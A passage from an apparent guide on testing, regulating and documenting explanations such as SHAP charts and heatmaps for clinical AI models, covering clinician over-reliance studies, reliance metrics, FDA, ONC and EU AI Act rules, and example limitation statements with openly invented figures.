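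A systematic review by Rosenbacke and colleagues found that explanations had mixed effects on clinicians' trust. As Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025) summarise the results in *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, explanations could raise trust when they were clear, concise and clinically relevant, but they could also have no effect, or lower trust when they were confusing, demanding or unsuited to the task. Lower trust can be the right response, for example when a heatmap reveals that the model relies on a shortcut.

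Newer studies still tend to measure trust without checking whether it is warranted. *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (Brown, Oguss and colleagues, 2026) compared three types of explanation for a model much like the ward model, with 39 nurses and physicians. Feature attributions increased self-reported trust and understanding the most. But the researchers built all five cases from patients with very high predicted risk, and an expert confirmed that they looked high-risk. No participant saw a false alarm, so the study can't show whether attributions would also increase trust in false alarms.

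## Testing an explanation with clinicians before use

A study can't detect harm if all its predictions are correct, as they were in *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*. Before showing an explanation to clinicians at work, a hospital therefore needs to test it in a simulated study of past cases with confirmed diagnoses, including many the model got wrong.

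### Four groups of clinicians

The team assigns clinicians to four groups that read the same cases but see different information alongside them. The table shows invented results for the X-ray model, as the percentage of cases each group diagnosed correctly.

| What radiologists see | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Film only | 80% | 50% |
| Film and prediction | 87% | 35% |
| Film, prediction and an uninformative explanation | 90% | 28% |
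| Film, prediction and the real heatmap | 91% | 27% |

The difference between the top two rows is the effect of the prediction, a gain of 7 points when the model is right and a loss of 15 when it is wrong. Adding the real heatmap gains another 4 points and loses another 8. Adding the uninformative explanation instead has almost the same effect, gaining another 3 points and losing another 7. The radiologists follow the model more because an explanation is on the screen, and what it highlights hardly matters.

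Psychologists call this kind of explanation placebic. For the ward model, it could be "The model calculated this risk from the patient's age and laboratory results", which is true but gives the nurse no new information. For the X-ray model, it could be a faint glow over both lungs. A heatmap from another patient would be false rather than uninformative, and a radiologist who noticed the mismatch might become more careful.

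Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, show why this group is worth including. They asked 189 members of the public to work out the best age to start claiming US Social Security. One group practised with useful explanations, one with placebic ones and one with none. People found the two types of explanation equally satisfying, but those given useful ones made significantly smaller errors in a later test than those given placebic ones. The same researchers had found this pattern with chess puzzles in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025).

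*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) found that written explanations of electricity forecasts raised confidence whatever they said, without improving accuracy. This is weak evidence about clinicians, because the participants were language models standing in for human readers. *Right, No Matter Why* (2023) tested people on health questions and found that AI advice with a bad explanation changed their beliefs no more than advice with no explanation. The mere presence of an explanation doesn't always have an effect, so a hospital has to test the explanations it plans to use.

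A hospital that has already decided to show the prediction could leave out the film-only group. It would still learn whether to add the explanation, but not whether the prediction itself does harm.

### Choosing the cases and the clinicians

If the X-ray model is right 90% of the time, a random set of 60 films will contain about six mistakes, which is too few to test whether clinicians notice them. The team could instead use 40 films that the model got right and 20 that it got wrong, choosing the 20 at random from its real mistakes because invented ones may be easier or harder to notice.

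Clinicians shouldn't learn during the study which predictions were wrong, or they may become more suspicious than they would be at work. Some will notice the extra mistakes anyway. *The Response Shift Paradigm to Quantify Human Trust in AI Recommendations* (2022) found that people using a poor AI were more sensitive to the quality of its explanations than people using a good one. A study that includes many AI mistakes may therefore underestimate the harm from misleading explanations.

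The cases should also allow the explanation to change clinicians' decisions. If everyone open to following the prediction already does so without an explanation, as Nagendran and colleagues suspect happened with their sepsis doses, adding one can't increase agreement. A short pilot will show whether clinicians disagree with the unexplained prediction often enough to test for an effect.

The explanations shown to clinicians have to be the software's real output, including the messy ones. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* instead used arrows added for the experiment.

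The participants should do the job the tool is meant for and have the training future users will get. None of the participants in the ultrasound study by Nicolson and colleagues had used heatmaps to analyse images before, so the results may not apply to practised users.

The study should present the case and the tool's prediction in the same order as the planned workflow. If the tool will show its prediction as soon as the film opens, a study in which radiologists record a diagnosis first will probably underestimate how much they will rely on it. But measuring reliance on a single case requires a diagnosis made before the radiologist sees the prediction. The team can use the planned order for the main comparison and ask for an initial diagnosis in an additional set of cases.

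### Random assignment or fixed stages

Random assignment to groups is the cleanest design, but it needs many clinicians because some are much better than others. If each clinician works under several conditions, researchers can compare the same person's results across conditions. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, counted 67 diagnostic studies that compared clinicians with and without AI. In 42 of them, the same clinicians read cases both ways or several readers interpreted the same cases. Such studies typically randomise the order of the cases or have clinicians switch conditions after a break.

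When all participants go through the conditions in the same order, as in the ultrasound study, the effect of practice can look like a benefit of the last condition. Nicolson and colleagues left at least 24 hours between stages, but they acknowledge that some participants may have been more confident at the end because they were doing the task for the third time. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* also used a fixed order, and showed the same lesions again after at least two weeks. A longer break helps people forget individual images, but it doesn't remove what they have learned about the task or the tool.

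Researchers can largely solve this problem by randomly choosing half of the clinicians to see explanations first and bare predictions second, while the other half see them in the reverse order, with different cases each time. It is best to show the uninformative explanation to a separate group, because clinicians who recognise one explanation as empty may ignore the real ones afterwards.

### Measuring accuracy and reliance

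The main result is accuracy, calculated separately for right and wrong predictions. Suppose a radiologist who sees the heatmaps ends up with the correct diagnosis on 36 of the 40 films that the model got right and 6 of the 20 that it got wrong:

accuracy when the model is right = 36/40 = 90%

accuracy when the model is wrong = 6/20 = 30%

Her overall score of 42 out of 60 (70%) is a poor estimate of her accuracy at work, because the team chose how many of the test cases the model got wrong. For a better estimate, the team takes her accuracy when the model is right (90%) and when it is wrong (30%), and weights each by how often that happens in practice. This gives 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 30% = 84%.

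Measuring reliance requires her first diagnoses as well, as *Explain To Decide* (2023) points out. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for two measures:

relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected after right advice / all wrong first answers that met right advice

relative self-reliance = right first answers kept despite wrong advice / all right first answers that met wrong advice

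Suppose the radiologist was wrong at first on 8 of the 40 films and corrected 4 of them. Her relative AI reliance is 4/8 = 0.50. She failed to use good advice on the other 4, which is under-reliance. On the other 20 films, she was right at first on 10 and kept her answer on 6. Her relative self-reliance is 6/10 = 0.60, and the remaining 0.40 is over-reliance. An explanation that helps her judge advice should raise both figures, but one that only makes her more compliant will raise the first and lower the second.

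Neither formula counts a clinician who replaces one wrong diagnosis with the model's different wrong diagnosis. Under the simpler definition in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), accepting any incorrect recommendation is over-reliance. The team can capture these cases with the switch fraction:

switch fraction = answers changed to match the model / first answers that differed from the model

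If the radiologist first disagreed with the model on 15 of the 20 wrong predictions and then switched to the model's answer on 6 of those 15, the fraction is 6/15 = 0.40.

For numerical estimates, the usual measure is weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (model's estimate − first estimate)

Suppose a sonographer estimates a fetus's age at 150 days, the model estimates 143, and she revises her estimate to 146. Her weight of advice is (146 − 150)/(143 − 150) = 0.57. The measure is unreliable when her first estimate is close to the model's. If she had started at 142 and ended at 145, it would be 3. Nicolson and colleagues therefore excluded cases where the first estimate was within a week of the model's.

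They also propose a way to judge whether reliance on a numerical estimate was appropriate. A clinician relied on the model if her final estimate was closer to the model's than her first one was. She should have relied on it if the model's estimate was closer to the truth than her first one. If the true age is 140 days, the sonographer's move from 150 to 146 was appropriate, and staying at 150 would have been under-reliance. If the model had estimated 155 and she had moved to 153, that would have been over-reliance. This measure counts a one-day move the same as a complete change of mind, so the team should also report weight of advice.

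Raees and Papangelis found that studies still measure reliance inconsistently, and they recommend standard measures. Until those exist, a team should publish the counts behind its ratios so that others can recalculate them.

### When an explanation pays off

An explanation that helps with right predictions and hurts with wrong ones can still be worth showing if the model is right often enough. Let p be the share of cases that the model gets right, g the gain from the explanation on those cases, and l the loss on the others. The explanation raises average accuracy if

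p × g > (1 − p) × l, which means p > l / (g + l)

Xu and colleagues' melanoma experiment with members of the public provides figures for g and l. Compared with the bare prediction, written reasons added 4.8 points when the AI was right (g) and subtracted 6.5 when it was wrong (l). The break-even point is therefore 6.5/(4.8 + 6.5) = 57.5%. The AI was right on 83.3% of the photographs, so the written reasons produced an average gain of 2.9 points.

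This calculation treats all errors as equally bad. But when a person accepts a wrong diagnosis from the AI, the two agree, and nobody may look any further. Suppose the hospital counts an error made on wrong advice as five times as bad as any other. The break-even point becomes

5 × 6.5 / (4.8 + 5 × 6.5) = 87%

That is above 83.3%, so the same experiment now supports hiding the written reasons. The answer changes when these errors count about 3.7 times as much as others. The hospital should choose this weight before it sees the results, because afterwards it will be tempted to pick one that gives the answer it wants.

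Both inputs to this calculation are uncertain. After adjusting for age, experience and other factors, Xu and colleagues estimate the extra loss at 6.2 points, with a confidence interval from a loss of 13.7 points to a gain of 1.3. If the loss were 13.7 points, the break-even point would be 74% even if all errors counted equally. If the written reasons did no harm, there would be no break-even point.

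In the model, g and l also stay the same whatever the AI's accuracy, although people may follow an AI less once they have seen it fail. The model doesn't distinguish a missed melanoma from an unnecessary referral, so a real calculation would need separate figures for each. It also leaves out reading time. Because the figures come from lay people, a hospital can use the method but can't assume the 57.5% applies to its clinicians.

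### How many wrong predictions to include

Suppose radiologists correctly diagnose 50% of the films that the model gets wrong, and the hospital wants to detect a fall to 43.5%, the same loss of 6.5 points. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs

n = 7.85 × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.435 × 0.565) / 0.065² ≈ 920 readings of wrong predictions

The melanoma experiment had only about 310 per type of explanation, which helps explain why the extra loss wasn't statistically significant on its own.

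If 46 radiologists each review 20 wrong predictions, they produce 920 readings. But the formula assumes the readings are independent, and readings by the same radiologist tend to be correlated. If that correlation is 0.05, the usual correction multiplies the required number of radiologists by 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95, so each group needs about 90.

Few hospitals have that many radiologists. They can pool staff with other hospitals, have each radiologist read under several conditions, or settle for detecting a larger harm. Detecting a fall from 50% to 30% takes only about nine radiologists per group, but a study of that size can't rule out a smaller loss, which could still matter. Under the break-even formula, with the melanoma tool's accuracy and a gain of 4.8 points, a loss of 24 points on wrong predictions would cancel the benefit of written reasons if all errors counted equally. If errors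 on wrong advice counted five times as much, a loss of only 4.8 points would cancel it.

### After deployment

If the explanation passes testing with clinicians, the next step is a small supervised evaluation with real patients. The DECIDE-AI guideline covers this stage. Strong and colleagues found that studies mostly use short-term measures of task performance, although clinicians' reliance can change later.

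The simplest measure to watch is the override rate, the share of predictions that clinicians reject. If it falls from 20% to 5% in six months, radiologists may have learned that the model is good, or they may have stopped checking. To tell which, the hospital should calculate the rate separately for predictions that a later scan or second reading showed to be wrong. If radiologists overrode 60% of those in January and 25% in June, they are relying on the model too much.

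This is harder for the ward model, because a correct warning can lead to treatment that prevents the deterioration, and the warning then looks like a false alarm. Someone therefore has to review a sample of records by hand. The hospital could also hide the explanation in a random tenth of cases, which would continue the comparison from the simulated study.

Explanations can drift while accuracy stays the same. Each month, the team should record how often each feature ranks first. If creatinine ranked first for 30% of patients in January and 12% in June, the patients, the laboratory or the software may have changed. To separate these causes, the team can keep a fixed set of old patient records and recompute their explanations after every update. Because the records stay the same, any difference beyond the method's normal variation between runs must come from the software, the model or the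 background data.

A hospital shouldn't count on its clinicians to notice from experience that a model is wrong. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, asked physicians to treat 60 fictitious patients. An AI had labelled half of the patients highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half not very sensitive, but the labels had no bearing on whether the drug worked. The physicians decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, with 118 physicians, 70% recovered with or without the drug.

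| | Highly sensitive | Not very sensitive | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug works: share treated | 89% | 56% | |
| Drug works: effectiveness rating (0–100) | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Drug useless: share treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Drug useless: effectiveness rating (0–100) | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

The physicians saw only some of the evidence because they chose which patients to treat. In the first experiment, each physician left only about three "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to show how such patients did without the drug. But each also treated about 27 patients with that label and 17 with the other. The treated patients in both groups were equally likely to recover, yet most physicians still thought the drug worked better for the "highly sensitive" group.

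The disease was invented and the physicians knew nothing else about the patients, so deferring to the AI may have been reasonable at the start. Vinas and colleagues also didn't say whether anyone had validated the AI, and many physicians may have assumed someone had. The AI gave no reasons for its labels, so the experiment didn't test whether an explanation would have made learning easier or harder. A simple table of recovery rates by label and treatment, compiled by someone other than the treating physicians, would have shown that the labels were false in both experiments and that the drug was useless in the second.

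## What regulators and reporting guidelines ask for

As of December 2026, American and European rules mostly concern information about a model as a whole, such as its purpose, its training data and its accuracy. None of the rules below specifically requires a SHAP chart or a heatmap, and providing one would not be enough to comply with any of them.

The two American agencies that matter most are the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, including some software, and the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which sets the certification rules for electronic health record software. In the European Union, the AI Act will add duties to the existing rules for medical devices.

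| Rule or guidance | Status | What it covers | Is a SHAP chart or heatmap enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA guidance on decision support | Final since January 2026, non-binding | The model and the basis for its recommendations | No, but it could contribute |
| FDA guidance on AI-enabled devices | Draft | The model | No |
| US, Canadian and UK transparency principles | Voluntary, since June 2024 | The model, and its logic when available | No, but it could contribute |
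| ONC source attributes | In force until 28 December 2026 | The model | No |
| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | From 2 August 2028 for medical devices | The model and how to interpret its output | No, but it could contribute |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Excludes most medical devices | The AI's role in a decision about a person | No |

### The American test of independent review

Some decision-support software is not legally a medical device in the United States, so the FDA doesn't regulate it as one. Under a law passed in 2016, the software must meet four criteria:

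1. It doesn't process medical images, or signals such as an ECG trace.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decision about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

The FDA's final guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains how the agency interprets these criteria. The current text, transcribed in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), dates from 29 January and replaced a version issued on 6 January.

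The X-ray model fails the first criterion because it analyses an image, and adding a heatmap can't change that. The ward model probably fails the fourth, because the FDA thinks a clinician making an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation. For example, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce device requirements for a tool that estimates the risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. It would enforce them for a version that predicts an event in the next 24 hours, which is also the ward model's time frame.

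Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the 2022 guidance placed the limit on urgent decisions under the third criterion. Moving it to the fourth didn't change the FDA's overall approach, and the agency still hasn't explained when a decision counts as time-critical. The developer of a model that predicts deterioration over three days would have to guess whether the limit applies or ask the FDA.

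The notes model has the best chance of meeting all four criteria. It reads discharge summaries, which the FDA counts as medical information, and readmission within 30 days is not an emergency. For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that the developer provide:

- the tool's purpose, its intended users and the patients it is meant for
- the inputs it needs, how to obtain them and how good they have to be
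- a plain-language account of the method, the development data and the validation results
- relevant information about the individual patient, including missing or unexpected input values

Only the last item concerns a single prediction, and a developer can provide much of it without feature attribution. For example, a warning about unexpected values would catch a mistyped lactate result.

The FDA adds that clinicians benefit from understanding how the software applied its logic to the patient, for example by matching the patient's data to the criteria in a guideline or comparing them with a reference database. A doctor can check either of these. If a SHAP chart shows that "lives alone" added 5 percentage points, she can confirm that the patient lives alone, but not that 5 points is a reasonable amount. The chart could support her review, but a developer who provided only the chart would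 have left out the data and the validation results. The notes model's written sentence would support her review less well, because a separate language model wrote it.

This test gives developers a reason to add explanations, because software that clinicians can review may avoid device regulation. It also assumes that clinicians who can review the basis for a recommendation will rely on their own judgment. The FDA recognises automation bias, or over-reliance on automated suggestions, and expects it to be worse in urgent situations. But in several of the experiments described earlier, explanations made people more willing to accept advice, including wrong advice, even when they had plenty of time. An unfaithful but convincing explanation could therefore help a tool avoid FDA review and also make its mistakes harder to catch.

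The FDA says some developers may need usability testing to find out whether their software meets the fourth criterion. The guidance isn't binding, and developers may make independent review possible in other ways.

Software that gives recommendations to patients or their carers is a device, however well it explains those recommendations, because the exemption covers only tools for health professionals.

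### Transparency principles for medical devices

The FDA, Health Canada and Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) have jointly published principles for software that is a device, such as the X-ray model. *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* defines transparency as clearly communicating appropriate information about a device, including its intended use, development and performance. The definition also includes the device's logic, meaning how it reached a result, but only "when available". A developer can therefore follow the principles without explaining individual predictions.

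A heatmap might count as information about the logic, but only if it shows how the model reached its result. The principles also cover known limitations and risks, so a developer who displays a heatmap should tell users what it can't show. MHRA's *Transparency for machine learning-enabled medical devices* (2024) contains the same principles for Britain. They are guidance in both countries and create no new legal duty.

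The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) gives more detailed recommendations on what developers should submit when they apply to market a device and what they should tell users. It includes an example of a model card, a short summary of a model's purpose, data, performance and limitations. In July 2026 the FDA still labelled this guidance a draft and "Not for implementation". A final version is on the B-list of the FDA's guidance agenda, which is for documents the agency will publish if resources permit. Developers can use the draft to see what FDA reviewers are likely to look for, but it isn't a requirement.

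### The end of source attributes

Since January 2025, certified health record software in the United States has had to give users 31 "source attributes" for any predictive tool it supplies, such as a sepsis alert. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), they cover who built and paid for the tool, its intended use, known risks and limits, training data, validation and performance, and maintenance plans. These attributes describe the model rather than why a particular patient got a certain score, so a SHAP chart wouldn't provide them. Developers also have to manage the tools' risks.

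Both requirements end on 28 December 2026. ONC proposed removing them in December 2025 and published the final rule, HTI-5, on 28 October 2026. According to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*, ONC dropped many of its other proposals after public comment, removing 14 certification criteria instead of 34, but went ahead with the changes to decision support. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) adds that the rule also removes the source attributes for tools based on clinical evidence or guidelines rather than predictions.

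ONC argued mainly that clinicians rarely opened the information while treating patients. It also thought that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. Most public comments on the change opposed it. Some commenters replied that the information was intended for the hospital staff who buy, approve and monitor software, not clinicians at the bedside. TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports that the American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the requirements as they were.

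The commenters have the better argument. The committee that decides whether to buy the ward model needs a description of the training data, even though nurses on shift have little use for one. Low readership among nurses is not evidence that the committee would ignore it. Hospitals can still get the information by requiring it in their contracts. Nonalgorithmic recommends doing this at purchase and again for every model update. A large hospital system may be able to insist on it, but a small one could find that harder.

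Nonalgorithmic also argues that the nondiscrimination rule is now the only federal minimum for tools outside the FDA's device review, which slightly overstates the change. To stay outside device review, developers still have to let clinicians review the basis for recommendations, and the FDA's advice on how to do that covers some of the same information, including intended use, data and validation. But the advice doesn't replace the lost duties to manage risks and to provide information about maintenance.

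### The EU AI Act

The AI Act classifies an AI system as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside body's assessment before sale. Most diagnostic software falls into this group. Article 13 will require the provider (usually the developer) to make such a system transparent enough for its users to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The instructions for use must cover the system's purpose, accuracy and known circumstances that could create risks. They must also describe, "where applicable", any ability the system has to provide information that helps explain its output.

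A provider whose system doesn't explain single predictions could therefore still comply with Article 13 if users can interpret the output in some other way. For the ward model, the provider might state which outcomes and what period the 18% covers, and report how often patients with such a score deteriorate. A SHAP chart could help users interpret the output, but the provider would still have to supply the rest of the instructions. A chart that led nurses to misinterpret the output would work against the article's purpose.

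Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to interpret its output correctly, taking into account the available interpretation tools, and to disregard or override it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. Adding a heatmap doesn't show that a radiologist can do any of this. A study in which radiologists used the heatmap and still rejected the model's wrong predictions would be better evidence.

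These duties don't yet apply to medical devices. The EU published an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, in its Official Journal on 24 July 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The law entered into force three days later, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). It postponed the start date for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, and Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* lists medical devices among those products. The new date for stand-alone high-risk systems is 2 December 2027, according to a European Parliament summary.

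The duties may also change before then. Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* describes a mechanism for limiting AI Act requirements where they overlap with other EU product laws, including those on medical devices. Until 2028, developers have to follow the existing medical device regulation, which requires instructions for use and information about risks but does not specifically require them to explain an AI's predictions.

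Article 86 of the EU AI Act is what people usually mean by the Act's "right to explanation". It lets a person ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role in certain decisions and of the main elements of the decision. But it covers only systems on a separate list of high-risk uses, and a diagnostic model isn't on that list merely because it is a medical device. The list does include emergency patient triage and decisions about eligibility for public healthcare services. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the duties on high-risk systems, so it may start to apply on a different date, and a hospital that uses AI for triage should get legal advice on the timing.

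Where Article 86 applies, the organisation using the system must explain the decision, not just the model's output. If a triage nurse sees a low risk score, examines the patient and sends him to the waiting room, he is entitled to know what part the score played and why she decided as she did. A SHAP chart shows only how the model arrived at the score. Article 86 turns part of the ethical case for giving reasons into law, but it doesn't require feature attributions.

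EU data protection law already gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of some fully automated decisions. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about a refused mobile phone contract, that handing over a complex formula isn't enough. The court suggested that telling the person how far different data would have changed the result could be enough. A hospital could find this out by changing the inputs and rerunning the model, but a SHAP chart doesn't generally show it. The right will rarely matter for the three invented models as long as a clinician makes the decision.

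### Guidelines for published studies

Reporting guidelines are checklists of what a paper should contain. Many journals ask authors to follow them, but they aren't laws. A paper that includes every item can still describe a bad explanation.

TRIPOD+AI (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) is a reporting checklist for studies that develop or test clinical prediction models. None of its 27 main items is specifically about explaining individual predictions. The checklist calls for enough detail for others to run the model and a discussion of the study's limitations. A paper could therefore follow the checklist without mentioning SHAP, or include a SHAP chart without saying which background patients it used.

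CLAIM, the corresponding checklist for medical imaging, is more demanding on this point. Authors who use a method such as saliency maps should describe it and explain how they validated it, a requirement that Tejani, Klontzas and colleagues kept in their 2024 update. CLAIM doesn't set a standard for that validation, so an author might report that radiologists found the maps sensible, which is evidence only of plausibility.

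DECIDE-AI (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022) is a reporting guideline for small early studies of AI tools in real clinical use. Researchers should describe the tool's output and how users saw it, which would include any chart or heatmap on the screen. They should also report how often users agreed with the tool and describe cases where users departed from its recommendations. This information would help a hospital judge how an explanation affected clinicians' decisions if the study had a comparison group without the explanation.

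CLIX-M, by Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2025), is the only one of the four devoted to explanations. Its 14 items cover the explanation's purpose and its clinical, decision and model attributes, including whether it is relevant to the clinical problem, whether it is reasonable and whether clinicians can act on it. A team should use these ratings carefully, since a reasonable explanation may not be faithful and acting on an explanation can do harm, as with the insulin bar in the simulated kidney model.

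### How often developers disclose limits

Audits of medical AI products have found large gaps in basic information, though they don't measure how often developers state the limits of an explanation. *Evaluating transparency in AI/ML model characteristics for FDA-reviewed medical devices* (2025) scored the public summaries of 1,012 devices on 17 items, such as the training data and the model's performance, and found an average score of 3.3 out of 17. Devices reviewed after the FDA and its partners published good-practice principles in 2021 scored only 0.88 points higher. Nearly half of the summaries reported no clinical study. Developers may have given the FDA more information privately, but a hospital deciding whether to buy the device wouldn't see it.

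*A trustworthy AI reality-check* (Fehr, Citro and colleagues, 2024) examined the public documentation of 14 radiology products approved for sale in the EU. The products' transparency scores ranged from 6.4% to 60.9%, with a median of 29.1%. One of the main gaps was missing information about limitations on where and how to use the products.

The cancer-imaging review described at the start is the closest thing to an audit of explanations in published research. Nearly half of the studies it covered reported no validation of their explanations, although such validation had been on the CLAIM checklist since 2020.

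## Writing down the limits of an explanation

The rules and guidelines leave developers to decide how to describe the limits of a particular SHAP chart or heatmap. In 2020, *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users with model facts* introduced the Model Facts label, a single page laid out like a drug's product information that describes when and how clinicians should and shouldn't use a model's output. The label covers the whole model, but a team can use it as a starting point for a similar page about an explanation.

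### The nine fields

| Field | What to write | Why it is there |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and reader | Who will read the explanation, what they may use it for and what they may not | A chart that helps a nurse spot a mistyped lab value can be dangerous as a guide to treatment |
| Method, version and settings | The algorithm, the model and software versions, how the software fills in missing inputs, and the scale | Changing any of these can change the explanation |
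| Comparison data | The number, source and dates of the background patients, or the baseline image and the films used for testing | The same prediction can have a different chart with different background patients |
| Meaning of the scores | What a bar or colour means, and the most likely misreading | A faithful explanation still misleads someone who takes it for a fact about the disease |
| Test results | Stability, faithfulness and (for images) localisation, each with a control | Nobody can judge faithfulness by looking |
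| Known failures and subgroups | Situations and patient groups where the explanation did badly, with counts | A good average can hide them |
| Evidence from users | Clinicians' accuracy with and without the explanation, with right and wrong predictions apart | Better overall accuracy can hide harm when the model is wrong |
| When to disregard it | Conditions that the reader can recognise on the spot | A clinician can't act on a warning about something she can't see |
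| Review and retesting | A named person, a date, and events that require an earlier test | Explanations can drift while accuracy stays the same |

If the team has no result for a field, it should write "not tested" rather than leave the field out.

The first field matters because people do use tools for the wrong purpose. *Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Mingels, Piehl and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of INFLUENCE, which estimates the risk that breast cancer will return after curative treatment. People used it to help choose the first treatment, which led to inadequate recommendations.

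Developers should fill in the page with clinicians. Mingels and colleagues interviewed eight Dutch clinicians and eight people who develop or introduce medical AI. Many of the AI experts said that developers often write the limitations section too vaguely, and that people without clinical training find it hard to judge which limits matter. They suggested writing the section with clinicians and watching for misuse while clinicians try out a prototype.

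### Two completed statements

Both statements are examples, and all their numbers are invented. The first assumes that the hospital compared the ward model with a readable one and kept the black box because it was clearly more accurate.

| Field | SHAP chart in the ward model |
|---|---|
| Purpose and reader | For ward nurses and doctors, to show which recorded values moved this patient's estimate away from the ward average, so that they can spot a wrong or outdated value. Not for choosing treatment. |
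| Method, version and settings | TreeSHAP on boosted-tree model 3.2, SHAP software 0.46. Missing features filled independently. Creatinine and urea share one bar. Scale: percentage points. |
| Comparison data | 500 adults from this hospital's general wards, chosen at random from 2025. Average predicted risk 6%. No intensive-care or maternity patients. |
| Meaning of the scores | "Lactate +7" means that SHAP assigns lactate 7 of the 12 points between this patient's 18% and the average of 6%. It doesn't mean that a normal lactate would lower the estimate by 7 points, or that lowering lactate would help the patient. |
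| Test results | Changing lab values within measurement error left the top bar in first place for 88% of 300 patients. Replacing the top-ranked value with a typical one moved the estimate by a median of 5 points, against 1 point for a value chosen at random. |
| Known failures and subgroups | Dialysis: the top bar changed in 15 of 41 patients after small changes in lab values. Missing lactate: the model assumes an average value, so the bar is near zero and can look like a normal result. |
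| Evidence from users | 48 nurses and doctors, past cases, March 2026. Correct decisions about calling for help when the model was right: 84% with the chart, 82% without. When it was wrong: 58% and 55% (difference 3 points, 95% confidence interval −4 to 10). |
| When to disregard it | A value on the chart is wrong or more than 12 hours old. The patient is on dialysis. You are worried about something that isn't on the chart. |
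| Review and retesting | Dr A. Example, deteriorating-patient lead. Retest by 1 March 2027, after any change to the model, software or laboratory equipment, or if a feature's share of first places moves by 10 points in a month. |

The second statement uses the results of the invented study of radiologists from the section on testing with clinicians.

| Field | Heatmap in the X-ray model |
|---|---|
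| Purpose and reader | For developers and the radiology quality lead, to suggest cues to test when they review the model's mistakes. Not for radiologists who are reporting films. |
| Method, version and settings | Grad-CAM on the last convolutional layer of DenseNet-121, model 2.1. Grid of 7 by 7 cells, each about 5 cm wide, smoothed to the size of the film. Each map has its own colour scale, so red doesn't mean a high score. |
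| Comparison data | Grad-CAM uses no baseline image. Test set: 400 films from this hospital, January to June 2026, with 120 pneumothoraces, 48 of them without a chest drain. |
| Meaning of the scores | Red marks the cells that did most to raise the score. It doesn't outline the pneumothorax, show what in the cell mattered or confirm the diagnosis. |
| Test results | Random weights: correlation with the original map 0.05. Retraining: similarity 0.49. Covering the reddest tenth of the film lowered the score by a median of 31 points, against 22 for other areas of the same size. Brightest point inside the radiologist's outline: 56 of 120. |
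| Known failures and subgroups | No drain: brightest point inside the outline in 16 of 48. With a drain: brightest point on the drain itself in 21 of 72. Skin folds: 9 of 11 false alarms had a map that looked convincing. |
| Evidence from users | Correct diagnoses when the model was right: 91% with the heatmap, 87% with the prediction alone. When it was wrong: 27% and 35%. |
| When to disregard it | Someone offers it as proof that a prediction is right. Nobody has yet edited the film to test the cue it suggests. |
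| Review and retesting | Dr B. Example, radiology AI lead. Retest by 1 September 2027, and after retraining, a new scanner or a change in image processing. |

The user evidence explains why radiologists don't see this heatmap. Showing it gains 4 points when the model is right and loses 8 when the model is wrong. With a model that is right 90% of the time, the average gain is 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 points and the average loss is 0.1 × 8 = 0.8. But this hospital had decided to count an error five times if it was made on wrong advice from the model, so the loss becomes 4.0, which is more than the gain.

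### Vague and usable wording

Readers can't act on a sentence that would be true of any model. The examples below compare general and specific entries for three of the fields, using the notes model with its highlighted phrases and written reason. The results are again invented.

| Field | Vague | Usable |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of the scores | "Highlights indicate important words." | "Replacing a highlighted phrase changed the predicted risk by at least 3 points. This doesn't show that changing the patient's circumstances would prevent a readmission." |
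| Known failures | "Performance may vary between patients." | "In summaries of more than 2,000 words, the highlights missed over half of the phrases that changed the prediction (31 of 50 summaries)." |
| When to disregard it | "Always use clinical judgment." | "Ignore the written reason if the linked passage is about a relative or an earlier admission." |

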